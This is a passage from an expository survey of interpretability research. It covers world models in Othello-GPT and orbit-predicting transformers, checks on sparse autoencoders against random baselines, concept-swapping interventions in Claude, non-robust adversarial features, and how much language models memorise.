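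The detector improved to about 75% when Cao and colleagues passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder before applying it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. The detector is still weak, and they didn't test whether the step length affects the network's moves. They also had the network play 1,000 games against itself, choosing moves at random according to its own probabilities. Only 885 games had no illegal moves, so the small chance of an illegal move each turn adds up over a game, even though the move the network rates most probable is almost never illegal.

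### Whether heuristics can add up to a world model

Researchers generally use "world model" to mean an internal representation of a system's state, and of how that state changes, that a network uses to make predictions. Othello-GPT arguably has one, because it represents the board, updates that representation after every move, and bases its predictions on it even when the represented board could not occur in a legal game. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the updates come from a single procedure or from thousands of small rules.

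Local rules can also be correct. On a given board, a move is legal if the square is empty and, in at least one direction, a run of the opponent's discs ends in one of the player's own. Counting every square, direction and length of run gives 960 such patterns, so a complete list would fit easily in Othello-GPT, which has over 16,000 hidden units. One commenter on Lin and colleagues' post thinks heuristics may be close to the best possible solution for this architecture, which might have to repeat any rule for each part of the board anyway. A network can also combine heuristics with something more systematic, such as the look-ahead that Jenner, Kapur and colleagues report in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*.

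The opposite view is that a model of a game should contain its rules, and that a collection of shortcuts only reproduces their effects. Working out the board from the moves is harder than checking legality because each capture depends on earlier captures, and rules like the one for A4 do this only approximately. They work if training included enough examples of them and their exceptions. The suspected error in how Go networks count liberties is what one would expect where training had too few such examples. Freeborn's test of compression also supports this view, since a long list of special cases captures less of the pattern than a short rule does.

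Both answers seem defensible, because the first is mostly about the board state and the second is mostly about how it changes. There is very good evidence that the network represents the board, but poor evidence that it updates the board by a general rule. Which label we choose matters less than whether the network would use the board for anything besides choosing moves. Decoding and intervention can't settle this, since they show which information a network uses for the task it was trained on, mostly on familiar kinds of input. Researchers need to give the network a new task to find out which information it uses more generally.

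### What a network assumes about a new task

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested a network's inductive bias, meaning which of the many rules that fit a few examples it tends to learn. A network that has learned to track the Othello board should tend to learn rules that depend only on the board.

Their inductive-bias probe tests a network's answers after further training, whereas the earlier probes read its activations. For Othello, they labelled each board 0 or 1 at random, trained a copy of the network a little further on 100 labelled lists of moves, and recorded its answers for other lists. They repeated this with 100 random labellings. One score measures how consistently the network answered for different lists that lead to the same board, and the other measures how well it distinguished lists that lead to different boards. On both scores, 1 is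 perfect and 0 is uninformative.

The researchers first tried an even simpler world, in which an object moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of five positions. The only rule is that it can't go past the ends. Every network they trained on sequences of these steps always predicted legal steps, yet the transformer scored only 0.48 for consistency and 0.68 for telling positions apart.

The table shows results for a transformer on Othello. The first column of figures is for a network that started the new task with random weights, and the second is for one that had already learned to predict legal moves.

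| Test | Random start | Trained on moves |
|---|---|---|
| Same board, same answer | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Different boards, different answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Which colour has more discs | 75.4% correct | 95.6% correct |
| Whether Black has more discs in the top or bottom half | 85.5% correct | 96.5% correct |
| Whether Black has more discs on the edge | 96.7% correct | 99.6% correct |

Training on moves did not improve the first score and lowered the second. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network doesn't use the board as the basis for new tasks. They found that it tends to group boards that allow the same next moves. The second score was 0.46 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. When they trained networks to output the whole board, the incorrect boards often still had the correct legal moves.

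The lower half of the table shows a clear benefit from the same training, though, and all three questions are about the board. The board can also be read almost perfectly from Othello-GPT, and this transformer learned from the same kind of games. The network may represent the board but not rely on it primarily when learning from only 100 examples with arbitrary labels, which would reconcile the results. The second score is also a harsh test, because a network that represented the board faithfully might still lose points for giving similar boards similar answers. So low scores show what the network doesn't rely on by default, but they are much weaker evidence about what it represents.

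### Routes through a city

Keyon Vafa and others had used a different behavioural test in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), with networks trained on routes through a city's streets, like those of taxi rides. If two routes end at the same junction and have the same destination, any continuation possible after one must be possible after the other, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations for both.

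A network trained on random routes scored perfectly on this test when the researchers considered only the next turn, but its score fell to 50% when they considered longer continuations. A network can therefore predict the next turn perfectly without having a coherent map, because many different junctions allow the same next turn.

The researchers applied the same tests to Li and colleagues' two versions of Othello-GPT. The network trained on random games passed. When they replaced some of its moves with other legal ones, it still completed nearly perfect games. The network trained on championship games failed almost immediately after such replacements. It had learned from about 112,000 games, compared with 20 million for the other network, and expert players avoid most legal moves. Li and colleagues' stronger probe could still read over 90% of the squares from the championship network's activations,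 so being able to read most of the board from a network doesn't guarantee that it will handle unusual moves.

### Accurate orbits and a nonsensical force

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses and could predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet:

F = G m_1 m_2 / r²

Here m_1 and m_2 are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The law also covers moons, tides and falling stones, which ellipses alone don't. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn something more like this law or more like the ellipses.

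Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position of every planet. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 symbols, much as a language model receives words. Its predictions for new solar systems explained more than 99.99% of the variance. One step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planets don't move.

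The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, using the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor. In a larger test, they trained it on forces from about 9,000 systems and used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula, to summarise its predictions for others. They did this for five samples and got five formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was

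F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m_1))

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. That goes a bit further than the experiment supports. By their account, they fitted the five formulas to different samples of the same network's predictions. A formula search returns a formula even when the predictions are just inaccurate, and it may then return a different one each time. The safer conclusion is that the network's predictions didn't follow Newton's law.

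A planet's orbit also reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass, because light and heavy planets follow nearly the same path around a much heavier sun. To compensate, the researchers included two true forces from every test system in the further training. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose masses do affect their motion, and again got a formula unlike Newton's. Missing information therefore doesn't fully explain the failure.

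In a control experiment, they gave a simple program the true masses, positions and velocities, and it predicted each force from the two most similar examples, weighted by similarity. Nobody had put Newton's law into the program, but the formula search recovered the law from its predictions all five times. The program succeeded because it compared planets by the quantities on which the force depends. The transformer had learned a measure of similarity that was excellent for predicting positions, but it lacked a suitable one for the new task of predicting forces.

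In a smaller test, Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions and ten true force values, without saying that the values were forces. The models mostly predicted the remaining values badly, but this result may not hold for later models.

### Making the force appear

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the network receives coordinates. When coordinates are given as 7,000 unrelated symbols, the network has to learn which symbols stand for neighbouring positions. In the network that Vafa and colleagues published, they found that the best linear read-out of a coordinate from its symbol explained only about 86% of the variance, and a circular orbit turned into a fuzzy cloud. With distances this inaccurate, the network could hardly calculate a force that depends on them.

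Supplying the coordinates as ordinary numbers solves this problem but lets small errors grow, because each prediction becomes part of the input for the next. Eventually the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues therefore added random noise to the earlier positions during training, which taught the network to correct such errors. With the right amount of noise, it predicted orbits better than networks that used symbols.

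Even so, the network's internal features were closer to Kepler's ellipses than to Newton's forces. With the last 100 positions as input, linear probes explained about 99.8% of the variance in the size and shape of the ellipse, but only about 90% for the force. When the researchers cut the input to the last two positions, the probes explained about 99.9% of the variance in the force and about 90% for the ellipse.

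Two positions are enough because Newton's law determines acceleration. If r_i is the current position, a_i the acceleration and Δt a short time step, then approximately

r_{i+1} = 2r_i − r_{i−1} + a_i Δt²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line at constant speed, so the network only has to learn the last term, which is proportional to the force. A network that predicts the next position from just these two inputs almost has to calculate something like the force, so this is close to direct supervision. With 100 positions, the network can fit an ellipse instead. It also predicted better with 100 positions, because it could average out the noise.

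The reply shows that ordinary transformers can represent the force, which answers the strongest version of the objection. But it also supports a weaker version, that training them to predict accurately doesn't lead them to represent it. Smooth coordinates and robustness to noise are sensible choices for many tasks, but the researchers limited the input to exactly two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law. Training for accuracy alone would have favoured the longer input, which leads the model to represent the ellipse instead of the force.

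However, learning the ellipse should still count as learning features. The network received no labels for the ellipse's size or shape, both have a clear meaning in astronomy, and they apply to any planet that orbits a single sun. They would be of little use for a planet with two suns, because its path is not an ellipse, though the force law still holds.

Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that represents the force would perform better in conditions unlike its training data. Their evidence comes from linear probes, and they did no interventions to test whether the network uses the information the probes decode. They also kept the sun's mass fixed, so the force depended only on the planet's position. Vafa and colleagues mainly tested whether a network would apply Newton's law to a new task after seeing a few examples, which would require more than a force that probes can decode.

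## Features found in large image and language models, and the comparison with untrained networks

Researchers who study networks trained on Othello or planetary orbits know in advance what the network ought to represent. Nobody knows this for photographs or ordinary text, so researchers who study large models often start from the activations and try to work out what they represent. They can discover features that nobody thought to look for, but they can also see learned concepts where training has produced none, because the inputs that activate a unit may have something in common for trivial reasons. The natural safeguard is to compare the network with an untrained one, and the most popular method for finding features has done badly in some of these comparisons.

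### Early finds in image and text networks

Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus examined an image network in 2014 and found edge detectors in its early layers and detectors for more complex patterns in deeper ones (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Soon afterwards, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues trained a convolutional network to sort photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and kitchens (*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, 2014). They showed people the parts of photographs that activated each unit most and asked what these had in common. Many units in the later layers each responded to one kind of object, such as beds or lamps.

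The network's training labels identified the scene in each photograph, but not the objects it contained or their locations. Detecting a bed helps the network recognise a bedroom, so training on scene labels can produce a bed detector.

David Bau and others later added controls. In *Network Dissection* (2017), they compared the units' activity with photographs in which people had outlined the objects, and found that object detectors began to appear only after about 10,000 training steps. In 2020 they switched off the 20 of one layer's 512 units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts. The network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from about 81% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while its accuracy across all scenes hardly changed.

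The best-known early example from text is the sentiment unit. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. Although training used no star ratings or other sentiment labels, one of the network's 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable. On a standard set of film reviews, this unit alone separated positive from negative reviews with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

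The researchers used labelled reviews to find the sentiment unit, but only after the network had finished training. When they held the unit at a high value while the network generated reviews, the reviews were mostly positive, and a low value made them mostly negative. A reviewer's opinion affects which words come next, so representing that opinion helps a network predict text.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

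Few units are this easy to describe. Many respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because of superposition, the overlap of feature directions that Henighan and colleagues studied in toy networks. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. Researchers collect many activation vectors x from one layer of a finished model. For each vector, the autoencoder computes a list of numbers z, one for each entry in its dictionary, and uses them to rebuild the vector:

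z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = b_dec + Σ_j z_j d_j

In the simplest version, *f* replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector d_j is the direction of entry *j*, usually with length 1. The dictionary often has 16 to 64 times as many entries as x has numbers, so many different combinations could rebuild the same vector. To favour combinations with few active entries, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_j |z_j|

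The first term measures the error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, whose strength is λ. Some newer designs drop the penalty and instead keep the *k* largest numbers in z and set the rest to zero.

Suppose the activation vector is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could reconstruct the vector exactly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, with a penalty of 7λ, or as 5 times the third, with a penalty of 5λ. Training favours the third direction, which is right if the network computes one feature in that direction but wrong if it computes two separate features that happen to occur together. The autoencoder is trained only on activations, so it can't distinguish these cases.

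To interpret an entry, researchers typically collect the passages that activate it most and ask a language model to describe what they share. They then test the description by giving it to a language model along with new passages and asking it to predict which ones activate the entry. This only tests when the entry is active. To find out what the entry does, they subtract z_j d_j from the activation vector, run the rest of the model and see how the output changes.

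In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) ran this test on two open language models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. From the weights alone, they picked entries that should promote a group of related words, such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". They removed 100 of these entries per layer, one at a time, and compared the effect with that of removing another entry of equal size that was active at the same position but promoted no such group. Removing the chosen entry changed the score of its top word more in 88–100% of the pairs, depending on the layer and model. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for the chosen entries and 0.02 to 0.13 for the others. Some difference was expected, because the chosen entries' directions pointed towards those words. The test confirms that the weights predict an entry's effect, but not that the entry is one of the model's natural units.

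### Millions of entries from one model

Adly Templeton and colleagues, who found the Golden Gate Bridge feature, published one of the largest catalogues of features in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). They trained three dictionaries on activations from a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active at a time, and these explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

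The Golden Gate Bridge entry responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the team had trained the dictionary only on text. Another entry responded to errors in code in several programming languages. The model predicted an error message when the researchers forced this entry to a high value on correct code, and predicted the output that correct code would have given when they forced it to a negative value on faulty code. The entry therefore does more than recognise particular faulty lines.

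The dictionaries also missed things that the model evidently knew. Claude could list all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found entries for only about 60% of them. About two thirds of the entries in the largest dictionary were also never active in a large sample of text.

### The same scores from random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained dictionaries on several untrained versions of these models, including ones with the original random weights and ones with new random weights that had the same average and spread as the trained weights. They sampled 100 entries from each dictionary, had a language model describe them, and measured how well it could use the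 descriptions to identify the words that activated each entry.

The scores were similar for trained and random models in many settings, and they overlapped for the largest Pythia model. They fell to about chance only in a control that gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector.

An untrained model still gives each word a fixed vector, and random layers can preserve the differences between words. A dictionary entry may therefore respond only to the word "Tuesday", which makes its activity easy to describe and predict. A person can interpret such an entry even though it doesn't result from training. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each entry's activity was spread over different words. The spread increased in deeper layers of the trained models, as one would expect if the features became more abstract, but not in deeper layers of the random models.

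The results vary across models. Heap and colleagues found a clearer gap between trained and random weights in their smallest models. They also cite two earlier studies that found a difference. In work by Trenton Bricken and others, description scores distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers. In work by Adam Karvonen and others on models of chess games, dictionaries found much more meaningful structure with trained weights than with random ones.

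### Two dictionaries for the same network

If a network has one true set of features, two dictionaries trained on it should find roughly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the entries one to one and counted a matched pair as shared if both the directions that activate them and the directions they output had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

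Dictionaries for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 entries each, shared only 30% of their entries. Those for the much smaller Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 entries each, shared 42%. Even with nine dictionaries, about 35% of the entries in a typical one had no match in any of the others. Larger dictionaries shared a smaller proportion of their entries. Dictionaries trained with the simple sparsity penalty overlapped more than those that keep the *k* largest numbers, and earlier studies of GPT-2 with smaller dictionaries had found over 90% agreement.

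Entries that appeared in more dictionaries tended to have better descriptions, but some unmatched entries were also easy to describe, such as one that responded to "the" and similar words in formal and legal language. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses. Entries can still be meaningful when two dictionaries disagree, but the disagreement means that the number of entries is not a reliable count of a model's features.

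### Dictionaries that are partly random

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data with known features. Each activation vector was a sum of about 20 directions, drawn from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Some directions occurred much more often than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth design recovered 43%. When all the directions were equally common, the fourth design recovered 99.9% of them and the other three found almost none.

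They then trained dictionaries on real activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and compared them with versions in which part of the dictionary stayed random. In one version, the directions d_j kept their random starting values. In another, the weights that determine when each entry becomes active stayed random. In a third, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions. The table gives the main comparison.

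| Test | Partly random dictionary | Fully trained dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Share of activation variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting labelled concepts from a few entries | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted changes to the model's output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row is the most damaging, because researchers had treated successful interventions as better evidence than descriptions. If a partly random dictionary allows equally good edits, a successful edit doesn't show that the dictionary divides the activations the way the model does. Still, the third version is less random than it sounds and can learn a good deal, because a cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. In Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space, an entry that starts at right angles to a feature can turn until its cosine with that feature is 0.6.

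### Doubt about the method and doubt about the network

Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the dictionary but left the language model fully trained, while Paulo and Belrose changed only the dictionary's starting point. Their results therefore give reason to doubt that sparse autoencoders find a network's features, but provide little evidence about whether the network has any. The artificial data was built to contain features, and most of the dictionaries still missed them. A partly random dictionary may work well because the trained model's activations contain so much information that even a poor tool can extract some of it.

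Heap and colleagues randomised the language model, and their result shows that description scores can't be used to tell a model that predicts text from one that can't. The result isn't evidence that trained models lack learned features, and the researchers say that some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation.

Many dictionaries contain entries that are active on a large share of all words, which seems to defeat the purpose of sparsity. These entries seem to reflect something in the model's activations, though some researchers took them for artefacts of training the dictionary. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) removed the directions of these entries from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new dictionary on what was left, which contained almost no such entries. When they instead removed the directions of an equal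 number of ordinary entries, the new dictionary still contained frequently active ones.

Some of the autoencoder's dictionary entries track a word's position in its sentence or paragraph, and removing certain others changes how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words. This is good evidence that the entries reflect something in the model's activations and are not just artifacts of the autoencoder. It doesn't show that they result from learning, since an untrained model's activations may also have a few dominant directions.

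Researchers found much of the other evidence for features without using sparse autoencoders, including the sentiment unit, the scene network's object detectors and Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board.

### Swapping concepts inside Claude

In July 2026, Anthropic published a large study of its Claude models that also didn't rely on a dictionary to find features. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for directions that dispose the model to produce a particular token, which is a word or piece of a word. For each layer ℓ, they calculated how a small change to the activation vector h_ℓ would change the final layer's vector at the same position and every later one. They averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

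J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

The model rescales its final vector and multiplies it by a matrix W_U to get a score for each token. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is therefore a direction in layer ℓ that tends to raise the score of one token, either immediately or later. The averaging removes effects peculiar to a single text. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured how much of the activation lay along the "spider" and "ant" directions, exchanged the two amounts, and left the rest unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, swapping that step with a randomly chosen alternative of the same kind produced the answer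 that fits the alternative in 54% of trials for the smallest model, Haiku 4.5, and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer "8", so that the swap simply replaced one answer with another. They also swapped the answers directly, which should take effect at the same depth if both swaps worked in the same way. The swap of the middle step took effect earlier, by about 17% of the model's depth, so the model seems to identify the animal first and then use it to find the number of legs.

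The researchers also tested whether the token directions matter more than the rest of the activation. They made a separate representation of each unstated concept by averaging activations over prompts that implied it, then split it into a part built from up to 25 token directions and a remainder. The first part explained only about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it produced the intended answer in 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. When they swapped the remainder but kept the relevant token directions at their original values, that figure fell to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect had passed through those directions.

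The model doesn't use these directions for every task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, even though the "Spanish" direction was active during that task too.

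In another test, the researchers deleted the ten most active token directions at each position in a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to produce. When they did this across the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions that require an intermediate step fell almost to zero, while performance on multiple-choice questions and sentiment judgements was almost unaffected. Accuracy on arithmetic problems also fell much less when the model could write out the steps. This suggests that the directions hold intermediate results that the model would otherwise need to write out.

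These are some of the most informative interventions on large language models, because each swap should produce a particular new answer. They also replace one ordinary concept with another instead of forcing a feature far beyond its normal range. An untrained network can't be tested in a comparable way, because it has no correct answer to redirect. However, the swaps often fail. In a wider test with sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the basic swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and a swap of double strength in 101. Number swaps did worst. The method also finds only concepts that a single token can name, so it can't reveal features people have no word for.

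The "global workspace" in the title comes from a neuroscientific theory of consciousness, which holds that the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once. Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition and now works at Google DeepMind, sets this comparison aside in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). He accepts that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory, and reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from another company. He is less convinced of the finer details and expects the lens to produce many false positives.

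### Structure that a model represents but doesn't use

The Spanish passages show that a concept can be active in a model without affecting the task at hand. This did no harm there, because the model could continue the text another way. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found cases where a model represents something it needs but fails to use it.

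In one experiment, researchers placed unrelated words on a hidden grid and gave a language model a long list of words produced by a random walk, in which each word is a grid neighbour of the one before. As the list grows, the model's activation vectors for the words come to reflect the grid, with nearby words getting similar vectors. Core Francisco Park and others had discovered this earlier. The model can't have learned this grid from its training text, because the words were assigned to positions arbitrarily.

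Lepori and colleagues then gave models examples of a simple rule, such as replacing each word with the one two steps below it, and asked them to apply it to a new word. Four open models mostly did poorly, with their best results around 40%, on a four-by-four grid. The same models did much better when given each word's coordinates, and some exceeded 75%, so difficulty with the rule doesn't fully explain the failure. The words' vectors also reflected the grid less well in the examples of the rule than in the walk, as if the structure had not carried over to the new task. Commercial models that write out long chains of reasoning did better, but not reliably.

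In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) improved the results without retraining by giving the model up to 32 complete demonstrations before the question. Each demonstration had its own random walk, examples of the rule and correct answer. Each also placed the words, all names of fruit, differently on the grid, so the model couldn't simply copy an answer. Accuracy rose for all three Qwen3 models they mainly studied, on all five layouts they tried.

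A probe could tell which words were neighbours about equally well with and without demonstrations, so the improvement didn't come from a clearer representation of the grid. Demonstrations did change where the model represented the grid, since probes trained on activations recorded with demonstrations failed on those recorded without them. The researchers also erased the directions the probe had found and compared the damage with that from erasing random directions. The difference was larger with demonstrations, which suggests that they made the model rely more on its representation of the grid.

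Matsutani and colleagues describe this reliance as partial and note that some of the improvement may come from shortcuts such as ruling out unlikely answers. Even so, the two studies together make it risky to conclude that a model uses a structure because a probe detects it, or that it lacks the structure because it answers wrongly. The same model can represent a structure but use it under only some prompts. This is also a reason for caution about Vafa and colleagues' experiments, in which networks did not rely on the Othello board when they learned a new task.

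### Patterns that predict but mean nothing to people

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that some of the patterns a network relies on may predict well without meaning anything to a person. An adversarial example is an image changed so slightly that people see no difference, but enough that a network misclassifies it. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that these changes alter real patterns in the image that predict its label but that people don't notice. Many researchers had previously treated such errors as flaws in the network.

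Their definition is easiest to state for two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. A feature is a function *f* that assigns a number to each image x, adjusted so that its average is zero. It is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robustly useful if it still does so after an opponent has made the most harmful small change δ to each image:

E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] > 0

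A non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second. It helps to classify ordinary photographs, but tiny changes can reverse it.

To show that such features exist, the researchers changed each CIFAR-10 training photograph slightly until a trained network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the resulting pictures look mislabelled, such as an obvious dog labelled "cat". The researchers trained a second network from scratch on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. When they had chosen the new classes at random, the second network was 63.3% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing.

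A stricter version of the experiment moved every label to the next class in a fixed list. A network that learned from the visible objects would apply the same shift to the test photographs and get nearly all of them wrong. The new network was 43.7% accurate, so it must have learned largely from the tiny changes. Memorised examples can't explain this result if the network compares images by what people see in them, because the training images that look like a test photograph have the wrong labels.

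The claim has survived in a narrower form. In a discussion published later in 2019, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learned nothing useful about ordinary photographs, so at least some adversarial examples are just flaws. Gabriel Goh found that visible features could account for part of the accuracy in the version with random classes, but not in the one with shifted labels. In *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) proved under restrictive assumptions that simple networks can learn to classify ordinary data from adversarial perturbations.

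The most serious challenge is that these patterns may not be useful across training methods. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Ang Li and colleagues tested them with other methods, including some in which a network learns from images without labels. The non-robust features became much less useful with these methods, while the robust ones remained useful. Non-robust features do predict labels on new photographs, but this evidence suggests that many are shortcuts that suit networks trained on labels and may be of little use to a network trained on the same photographs for another purpose.

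## Stored answers and general procedures in language models

A language model's training text contains the answers to many of the questions people ask it. If a model correctly names Mount Everest as the tallest mountain, it has presumably stored the fact, since no calculation would produce it. If it correctly gives 21 for (7 − 4) × 7, it may have stored the answer or worked it out, and the answer alone doesn't show which. Researchers therefore have to look for other differences between stored answers and general procedures, starting with how much space stored answers take up.

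### How much a model can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured memorisation by compression. If a model gives the next token a probability *p*, a program that uses the model's predictions can write that token down in about log₂(1/p) bits. A model that has memorised a passage can compress it into very few bits, but so can a model that predicts it from general knowledge. To separate the two, the researchers compared the trained model with a reference model that represents general knowledge:

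memorised bits = log₂(1/p_ref) − log₂(1/max(p_ref, p_model))

Here p_ref and p_model are the probabilities that the reference model and the trained model assign to the whole passage. If the passage takes 100 bits to encode with the reference model and 70 with the trained model, the trained model has memorised 30 bits of it. If the passage takes 110 bits with the trained model, the count of memorised bits is zero. Suppose the training text includes the 31 digits of 2^100. A model that can calculate powers may reproduce the digits without having memorised them, and the count stays low if the reference model can calculate this power too.

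Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can store by training transformers on random data, which has no general patterns to learn. Each passage consisted of 64 tokens drawn at random from a list of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information. The models had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters and were trained on increasingly large sets of passages. They memorised small sets completely, but beyond a certain size the total amount they stored stopped growing. This limit was roughly proportional to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision for the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. Training may not find the most efficient way to store the data, so the true capacity could be somewhat higher.

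At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters can hold about 3.6 billion bits. If it trains on a trillion tokens, that is 0.0036 bits per token, whereas each random token in the experiment took 11. Real text takes fewer bits because it is easier to predict, but not nearly few enough to close the gap. The estimate is extrapolated from much smaller networks, but it would have to be too low by an enormous factor for a model of this size to store everything it trained on.

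The average is a poor guide to any particular passage, though, because a model need not spread its capacity evenly. Suppose a book has 100,000 tokens, and a model that predicts English well still needs three bits to store each one. Memorising the whole book would take 300,000 bits, about a millionth of the capacity of a model with 70 billion parameters.

Some models have memorised whole books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) measured how likely models were to continue an extract from a book with exactly the next 50 tokens. To do this half the time, a model must give each correct token an average probability of about 98.6%, and general knowledge of English isn't enough to predict original prose that well. The results varied widely across 200 books and 14 models. For some books, most models showed little memorisation, but the 70-billion-parameter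 versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 appeared to have memorised most of several books and all of a few. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) also reports recovering long passages of copyrighted books from four commercial models.

Morris and colleagues, by contrast, found little sign of recitation in models trained on very large amounts of ordinary web text. Given the first 32 tokens of a passage, these models completed training passages hardly more often than passages they had never seen, so their successes came from text that was easy to predict. Models trained on small sets could complete every training passage. But the researchers had carefully removed duplicates from the training set, whereas a famous book probably appears many times on the web, in full or in quotations. The two findings are compatible if models mainly recite what they have seen repeatedly.

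Their measure can also miss memorisation of such passages. The reference model for text was trained on a larger dataset that included the measured model's training data. If both models have memorised a famous speech, the subtraction counts it as general knowledge. The measure is therefore better at detecting what one model has memorised from its own training set than at distinguishing recitation from understanding.

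### Which documents an answer depends on

Another approach is to find the training documents that made a model more likely to give a particular answer. In principle, researchers could remove one document, train the model again and see how the answer changes, but nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Let f be the logarithm of the probability of the answer and L(x) the loss on document *x*. Then

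influence of x = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

The gradient ∇L(x) shows which weights training on the document would change, and ∇f shows which weights affect the answer. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Weights move further in directions where the loss curves less. The formula resembles Domingos's tangent kernel, but it includes this curvature and applies to the model at the end of training.

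Suppose a model has a single weight *w*, which it predicts for every input. Training it by squared error on the values 1, 2 and 3 sets *w* to their average, 2. If the loss is half the squared error, H is 1, and the formula predicts that a small increase in the value 3's weight in the loss raises *w* by the same amount. Removing the value 3 reduces its weight from 1/3 to 0, so the estimate is 2 − 1/3 = 1.67. The true average of 1 and 2 is 1.5, so the estimate has the right direction and roughly the right size. It becomes more accurate when each example is a smaller part of the data.

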